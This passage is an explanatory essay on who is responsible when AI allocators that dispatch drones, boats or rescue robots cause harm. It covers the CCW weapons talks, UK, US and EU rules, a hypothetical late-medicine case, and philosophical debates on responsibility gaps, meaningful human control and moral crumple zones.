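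Britain has a broader rule. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers AI across the ministry, so it would apply to an unarmed allocator that an army unit used for flood relief. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI and to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. It builds on a 2022 ministry principle that people must clearly establish human responsibility for an AI system and define how they will control it. An American unit with the same unarmed boats would be outside Directive 3000.09, although the software and testing rules would still apply to it.

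### The weapons talks in Geneva

Governments have been discussing common rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on the subject from 2024 to 2026, and on 4 September 2026 it agreed by consensus on a set of "elements" for a possible instrument.

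Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed a working description of the weapons, the application of the laws of war, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

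#### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

The December draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and stated that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The following March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the statement on responsibility and accountability. It also wanted states to be clear that the "chain of human command and control" in the draft's next paragraph must always be human.

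In the last week of talks, the chair suggested "control and human judgement" instead. Delegations spent an afternoon on the change, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript. Israel argued that the old order could suggest ongoing human control while the weapon operates. In its view, people can exercise judgement earlier, through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the system. Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation, citing air defence, where a missile arrives within seconds and nobody has time to intervene.

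The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told delegates that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Users must therefore be able to anticipate, direct and limit what the weapon does. For an allocator, meeting this requirement would depend mainly on the limits of authority that a commander sets beforehand, such as an area the drones may not leave.

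Bangladesh worried that if people could exercise control "indirectly", their involvement might become merely remote or procedural. An operator has only this kind of involvement if her ten-second veto expires while she is reading another screen. Panama considered human control necessary for determining who is legally responsible after a war crime. The United Kingdom thought accountability should rest on controls throughout a system's life and warned against looking for it at a single point. The British view fits how these systems are built, but if twenty people each exercised a little control over several years, a prosecutor may find none of them responsible enough to charge.

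In den Bosch used the new order when he presented the agreed elements, so it seems to have survived. The sentence about machines is less certain to have survived. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported just after the agreement that the text was not yet public. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The December wording therefore cannot safely be quoted as the agreed wording.

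#### Which allocators the elements describe

Hours before adoption, the chair read out how the group understood its description of the weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' intent. He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system still fits the description.

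So the description apparently doesn't cover an allocator that divides six drones among three tanks an officer has picked, but it does cover one that receives the order "destroy any tanks in the valley". It doesn't cover the flood allocator, which isn't a weapon.

Turkey stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations and don't require constant direct human control. It also understood them to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. This is one state's reading, but it shows that states may agree on the word "control" without agreeing on what it requires. The ICRC (2026) had welcomed the draft in August as a record of where states agreed, but argued that it needed several more elements to deal with the main problems.

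#### Two more years

The treaty's members met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol and named the erosion of accountability among the dangers of delay. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The 128 members decide by consensus.

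States agreed on another mandate for the experts, covering 2027 and 2028. The group will continue to develop an instrument and should recommend its legal form in 2028, according to Anews. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations refused the word "negotiate", the conference's president told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Until states adopt a binding instrument, a commander who uses an armed allocator has to follow the existing laws of war and her own country's rules.

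### What governs a civil rescue fleet

A fire service can ignore Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva talks, but traffic, shipping and aviation rules still apply to each vehicle, regardless of which software dispatched it.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, but it lists as high-risk any AI intended to dispatch emergency services or set priorities in dispatching them. An allocator that decides whether the school or the clinic gets the boat would probably qualify. Its provider would have to manage risks, build in logging, and design the system for human oversight that takes automation bias into account. The service using it would have to assign competent people to supervise it and keep the logs for at least six months. These duties did not yet apply in late 2026.

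In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the federal disaster agency, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI. This covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect health and safety, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. But the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in its AI directive, provided the waiver complies with the law and government-wide policy and the reasons are recorded. A town's fire brigade isn't part of DHS, so it is subject to state and local rules.

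The European Union has also changed its product liability law for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under the new rules, software counts as a product, and an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses.

### The late medicine

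Suppose the clinic is 6 kilometres from the depot by road, and the supplier's table lists the ground vehicle's speed as 20 kilometres an hour. The allocator calculates that the trip will take 18 minutes, within the commander's limit of 20 minutes. But the listed speed is for an empty vehicle on a dry road. Carrying the medicine through mud, the vehicle travels at 12 kilometres an hour, and the trip takes 30 minutes. The testers ran thousands of simulated floods without finding the error, because the simulator used speeds from the same table. The commander saw a plan that delivered the medicine on time, and she approved it.

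With the correct speed figure, the run-time monitor would have rejected the ground vehicle. Assuming the drone could carry the box, it could have reached the clinic in 15 minutes, so the wrong figure delayed the medicine by 15 minutes.

| Link | What this link had to know and do | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | State the speed and the conditions in which it holds | Did the contract ask for the loaded speed? |
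| Tester | Check the supplied data against a real vehicle, and report what nobody checked | Did anyone cut a timed drive from the test plan? |
| Approving official | Approve the system only for conditions that the evidence covers | Did the approval extend to mud and full loads? |
| Commander | Know those conditions, set the limit, and question a plan that doesn't fit what she can see | Was there any sign that 18 minutes was too short? |
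| Operator | Watch progress and step in while it can still help | Could she have met the limit once the delay showed? |
| Rescue service, or the state | Provide training and staff, investigate, and compensate | Can it recover the money from the supplier? |

The supplier made the first mistake, but its lawyers could point out that 20 kilometres an hour was true of an empty vehicle. If the data sheet stated that condition and the rescue service copied the number without it, much of the fault moves to the service. The location of the error also matters, because Europe's new rules treat software as a product but not information as such. A wrong speed inside the allocator can make the software defective. Liability is less clear if the error is on a data sheet, although misleading instructions may make the vehicle itself defective. The Pentagon's rule on AI-generated code wouldn't help with a number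 someone typed in by hand.

One timed trip with a loaded vehicle would have exposed the error. Skipping it was not necessarily careless, because a test team with three days and a hundred values to check has to choose among them. If the testers reported that they had not checked the speeds, the official who approved the system took the risk knowingly. If they reported only "3,000 missions, no failures", the official may not have known about the risk.

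The commander is accountable in every version of the scenario because it was her mission. Whether she deserves blame is a separate question, and so is her legal position, which depends on what information she had. If the approval stated that the speeds were valid only on dry roads, and it had rained all day, she had reason to ask for a margin. If the approval didn't mention roads at all, a court would find it hard to explain what she should have done differently.

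The operator had almost no chance. To meet the limit, she would have had to call the drone back from its flight to the levee, load a second box of medicine and send it to the clinic. If she acted after *t* minutes, the drone would need *t* minutes to return and 15 to reach the clinic, so the box would arrive on time only if

2*t* + 15 ≤ 20,

or within two and a half minutes, even if loading took no time. By then the ground vehicle should have covered 833 metres and had covered 500. An operator watching three robots could easily miss a gap of 333 metres, and an investigator who blamed her for missing it would be asking for something the system was never designed to let her do.

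A patient harmed by the delay would probably sue the rescue service first. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), a close English precedent, an ambulance took 40 minutes to reach a woman having an asthma attack, and she suffered a respiratory arrest. The Court of Appeal held the ambulance service liable because the service had accepted the call and had no good reason for the delay. The patient at the clinic has a somewhat weaker case, since the rescue service promised the medicine to the clinic and may not have known that she was there. She would also have to prove that getting the medicine at minute 15 or 20, instead of minute 30, would have spared her harm.

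The judges in *Kent* noted that the case was not about how to share out scarce resources, and neither is a case about a wrong speed. But if the medicine had been late because the commander sent her only free vehicle to the school first, the patient would be challenging a choice between two groups of people in danger. Courts are much more reluctant to second-guess such choices.

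## Whether a commander can fairly be blamed

Blaming someone means judging that they did wrong and that others are right to resent it. A court can order a rescue service to pay compensation for delivering medicine late, and a navy can remove a captain who was asleep, without making this harsher judgement. Some philosophers argue that machines whose behaviour is learned will cause harms for which nobody deserves blame.

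### The responsibility gap

The argument has four steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody fully controls or foresees what a learned system will choose.
3. The system can't bear the blame itself.
4. So for some of the harms it causes, there is nobody to blame.

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that users have control over an ordinary machine because they know from a manual, or from common knowledge, what it will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. But no manual could list for a commander which robot a learned allocator will send in every possible flood.

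Matthias's closest example to an allocator is a group of lifts in an office tower, controlled by software that learns from the traffic where to send each lift. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The maker might have been able to prove that waiting times would improve overall, but couldn't have predicted this wait. Matthias adds that software that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some errors to learn.

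This last point is weaker for an allocator that finishes training before it goes into service. Investigators can replay its choices, and testers can examine the exact version that will direct the robots, though they can't try every flood. Matthias also argues that statistics, such as a finding that 97% of lifts run close to their best, don't rule out an error or settle who is responsible for one. He is right about the individual error, but the figure helps show whether installing the lifts was reasonable.

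In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow (not the Sparrow who wrote about testing) applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an aircraft that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the buyers of this risk, and can't predict what a machine will do once it learns from experience. The commander's orders influenced the aircraft's choice but didn't determine it. The machine can't suffer, so it can't be punished.

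Sparrow adds the premise that in war somebody must be responsible for each death. He argues that an army that ignores this treats its enemies like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. If nobody is responsible, using the weapon wrongs its victims, and making the commander take responsibility anyway wrongs her. He concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

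His argument applies only to a machine that can choose its own goals but cannot suffer. People set the goals of current allocators, so Matthias's more modest argument fits them better.

### What an allocator adds

An allocator replaces the staff officer who would otherwise choose which crew goes to the school, and self-steering robots replace the crew. This removes several people who might have deserved blame.

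The commander is also further from the harm. She didn't choose the boat, and the boat may have done exactly what the allocator ordered. Hepworth and colleagues expect that a machine given part of a mission could divide it and delegate the pieces to other machines, which would put her even further from the harm.

Requiring an operator to approve each assignment doesn't fully solve the problem. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose display labels other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides to fire, but relies on the software's label. An operator is in much the same position if she approves sending the boat because her screen gives its journey as 12 minutes.

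An allocator is easier to control than Sparrow's aircraft in one respect. It chooses from a list of robots and tasks, so engineers can block some choices in advance and record the rest. A commander who didn't use these blocks and records couldn't fairly complain afterwards that she had no control.

### A death that testing could not have predicted

The late medicine is a poor test of the argument because timing one trip would have revealed the wrong speed. A harm that careful people would have missed would be a better test.

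Suppose the rescue service now has twenty robots, too many for software to find the best plan in time, so the service uses a learned policy. The policy has completed 2,995 simulated missions without a serious failure, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1%. A separate search for failures found none, and trials on the river went well.

During a real flood, the phone mast fails and cuts off headquarters. The allocator, which runs on a vehicle near the river, can still reach the robots and carries on alone, as the commander has authorised. Two reports of trapped people arrive within a tenth of a second of each other. The allocator sends a ground vehicle that takes 25 minutes to reach the school, although a boat could have been there in 12. A man at the school drowns after 20 minutes.

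The travel times were correct, and the plan stayed within every limit. The commander had required somebody to reach the school within 30 minutes, which the engineers and the fire service had considered reasonable. When investigators replay the decision with the reports arriving a second apart, the policy sends the boat. Nobody had a reason to test what it would do when they arrived a tenth of a second apart.

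### Whether someone is responsible after all

One reply is that the commander accepted the risk when she deployed the allocator. Sparrow compares this to ordering artillery fire, where the officer accepts that some shells may miss and is responsible if they do. He thinks the comparison fails once weapons really choose their own targets. Simpson and Müller (2015) disagree in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, pointing out that nobody excuses adults who arm child soldiers on the grounds that the children made their own choices.

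One argument compares blame for a machine's failure to blame for a bridge collapse. Engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability it ought to have given the costs and dangers. The driver is responsible if a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for five tons, and the builders are responsible if it collapses because they put too much sand in the concrete. But if the bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

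According to Simpson and Müller, military robots must pose less risk to civilians than an all-human force would, and as little risk as technology allows. Even if the regulators, engineers and commanders all do their jobs, there may still be some deaths for which nobody is to blame.

The drowning seems to be one of them. Suppose that human dispatchers make a fatal mistake of this kind in four floods out of a thousand, that the allocator does so in at most one out of a thousand, and that nobody could have built a safer one. Then deploying the allocator was the right decision. Suppose also that the chief of a neighbouring town deployed the same allocator on the same evidence, but the two reports there arrived a second apart and everyone lived. The two chiefs made the same decision, so it is hard to see how only one of them did wrong.

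The reply works when deployment was a bad decision. With only three robots, for example, a laptop could have listed all six plans and picked the best, so using a learned policy would have added risk without any benefit. Deployment can also be wrong if a good average hides a greater danger to some people. Simpson and Müller discuss an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are likely to die. One policy halves everybody's risk, and 20 die. Another reduces the deaths to 11, but one million people now face a risk of 1 in 100,000, five times what it was before. The second policy saves more lives but is open to a moral objection. An allocator that saved more people in town by always leaving the outlying farms until last would be open to the same objection.

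#### Sharing the blame

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by looking at the military chain of command as a whole. This approach fits the case of the late medicine well, because the supplier, the tester and the approving official may each have made a small mistake, and those mistakes may together explain the delay.

There is no blame for the drowning to divide among the supplier, the testers and the commander if each of them took reasonable care. An inquiry might find that they had all assumed somebody else was checking the timing of messages. This reasoning would not apply then, because careful people could have found the fault.

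#### Accepting blame in advance

*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) proposes that a senior person agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever the machines do, which it calls a "blank check". A ship's captain already accepts something similar, because she answers for her officers' actions even when nobody can trace those actions to her. The senior person must agree freely, knowing that the machines may act in ways nobody predicted. The machines should not be deployed if nobody is willing to agree.

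This is the only reply under which someone can be blamed for the drowning. It also gives the commander a strong reason to insist on good tests. But Champagne and Tonkens acknowledge that their proposal works like scapegoating, and they rely on consent to make it fair.

A commander's consent can justify some penalties. If she promised to resign after any avoidable death, it is fair to hold her to that promise. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't mean that she did wrong, just as agreeing to pay a friend's debt doesn't mean that you borrowed the money. Prison would be hard to justify for a drowning that she had taken every reasonable step to prevent. Fear of prison might also lead the next chief to refuse the allocator and go back to dispatchers who make four times as many fatal mistakes.

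#### The people behind the machine

Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of a responsibility gap. They argue that "a chain of responsibility is always present" because people decide to build, approve and deploy every such system. This is a useful reply to anyone who says "the computer did it". In the drowning case, investigators could name the person who made each of those decisions.

But finding the people who made the decisions doesn't show that any of them decided badly. The chain ensures that somebody can explain the death to the man's family, apologise and arrange compensation. The family may also get much of what Sparrow thinks relatives are owed, since the commander can explain that she used the allocator because the evidence showed it would save more lives. She can be accountable in this way without deserving blame.

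So there is probably a gap, but it is small and affects only blame, not accountability. People also suffered harm that was nobody's fault long before machines could learn. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. The greater danger is that people will claim this excuse when they don't deserve it. A service that skimped on testing would have an incentive to call its failures unforeseeable, so outsiders need to see the test reports as well as the mission record.

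### Meaningful human control

Designers can try to keep people in control from the start, instead of looking for someone to blame afterwards. Campaigners and diplomats adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" for this but didn't agree on what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for it.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If the commander wants the boat at the school because it can get there soonest, the allocator should change its choice when the boat slows down and another vehicle would be quicker. It shouldn't change its choice because two reports arrived a tenth of a second apart, since that gap was nobody's reason for choosing a vehicle.

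Under the tracing condition, the result must always be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. A commander who knew only that the allocator had "passed its tests" wouldn't qualify, even if she had signed every form.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough for control, because a person may press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. She may also have too little information, or control only a part of the process that hardly affects the outcome. For example, an operator has little control if she has ten seconds to veto an action but needs 20 seconds to read the information about it.

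Testers can check for tracking by changing one input at a time, as they do to check whether an explanation is faithful. These tests can reveal that a policy responds to the wrong things, but they can't prove that it never will. The policy involved in the drowning responded to the commander's reasons in every test but failed to do so during use.

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues, who would replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command, have a stricter idea of control in mind, which requires an operator who can step in. They list four elements that earlier definitions tend to share:

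- trained operators who get clear information
- a way to step in, with enough time to use it
- a well-tested, predictable system
- a framework of accountability from the first design to retirement.

They would probably keep most of this list, but they object to requiring the second element at all times. They think it makes little sense to buy a system because it can act alone and then forbid it from doing so. Someone who has to follow and approve every choice loses the speed she bought the system for. An enemy could also stop the mission by jamming the radio.

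Under meaningful human command, the machine acts alone within the commander's intent. Responsibility then depends more on the whole unit's controls, including its training, procedures and rules of delegation, than on one person's ability to stop the machine. Hepworth and colleagues argue that this is closer to how armed forces already assign responsibility.

A critic could object that this leaves the commander with nothing to check. While the link is down, she can't see what the machine is doing. When the link returns, an intent as broad as "keep everyone alive" can justify almost anything the machine did. In the fictional evacuation, the vehicle had already begun a detour beyond its limit when the commander approved it, so even a number in the order didn't decide whether the detour was allowed. If a commander can approve every departure from her order afterwards, her intent doesn't limit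 the machine much.

A commander does most of her checking before and after the mission. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to train with the machine in realistic conditions until they know its limitations. In their evacuation story, the army also tested and certified the vehicle for such missions months earlier. Before the mission, the commander can read the results of missions run without a communications link, question the back-brief and decide what the machine may do if it loses contact. Afterwards, she can compare the record with her orders.

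This is a good reply if somebody can tell whether the machine kept to its limits, as with "reach the school within 30 minutes" but not "act in the spirit of the mission." The commander also needs the authority to refuse. If her superiors order her to use an allocator whose test results she has never seen, she has nothing to check.

The two ideas are closer than their names suggest. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require constant intervention. A commander could meet both of their conditions if her orders contain precise limits, she understands the machine, and the machine responds to her reasons. A rescue service could reasonably ask its operator to approve hard-to-reverse choices while the link works, and rely on limits set beforehand when it doesn't.

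Neither approach would have saved the man at the school. Headquarters couldn't intervene without a link, and the allocator stayed within its limits. A tighter limit might have saved him, but nobody had evidence before the flood that the school needed one.

### The moral crumple zone

People may still blame someone who had little control over a system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares a human operator in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

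One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to close. They then reduced the emergency cooling, which made the accident worse. They made a mistake, but the panel had misled them. An operator whose screen shows that the boat has received an order, when the software has only sent it, could easily make the same kind of mistake.

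The case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 is harder. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. American investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and for doing too little about drivers' tendency to stop paying attention. She was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road. But blaming only her leaves out the people who put her alone in a car that rarely needed her and who relied on her to stay alert.

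A badly designed attempt at human control can make an allocator's operator a crumple zone. Suppose an agency adds a ten-second veto mainly so it can tell the public that a human is in charge. The veto stops few bad assignments, but after an accident the record will show that the operator didn't object.

A commander who signs a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the system does, might also be blamed for a fault she didn't cause, just as an operator might. Champagne and Tonkens could answer that she agreed to this and was free to refuse, while the operator may only have been on shift that night. That difference is important if she could have refused without losing her job. But even if she accepted willingly, her resignation shouldn't end the inquiry, because the next commander would inherit the same faulty software.

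### How people divide blame

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) examined how people judge humans and machines that make the same military decision. Participants read about a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone deciding whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound when the strike could kill a child. Most were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI (72%), and about half were comfortable judging the drone (51%). More than 80% of those who were comfortable thought that the strike should go ahead, regardless of who or what decided. But they blamed the pilot and the machines differently, depending on whether the strike went ahead. The researchers suggest that people more readily saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify the act.

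In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart gave 347 people a story about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The results suggested that people shift more blame from the human user to the system when the system is more sophisticated. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Kneer and Christen tested a version of Sparrow's story in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it.

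Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) got a result closer to what Elish would expect. Their paper, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, concerned a car whose control was shared by two drivers, each either a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error that killed a pedestrian, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, people blamed the machine less.

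So, depending on the story, people may blame a user less because the machine is sophisticated, or blame a machine less because a human also made a mistake. None of the stories had an allocator between a commander and a group of robots. Participants also read a short description of what had happened, while real investigators may need months to find out.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind couldn't settle who deserves the blame, because it measures what people think, and people can be unfair. The operator couldn't see the assignment because the link was down, and that would still be true if nine out of ten people blamed her for the drowning. Their answers would be a good reason to protect her. Before the flood, the service could put in writing what she will be able to see and stop, so that the inquiry doesn't begin by assuming she could have saved him.
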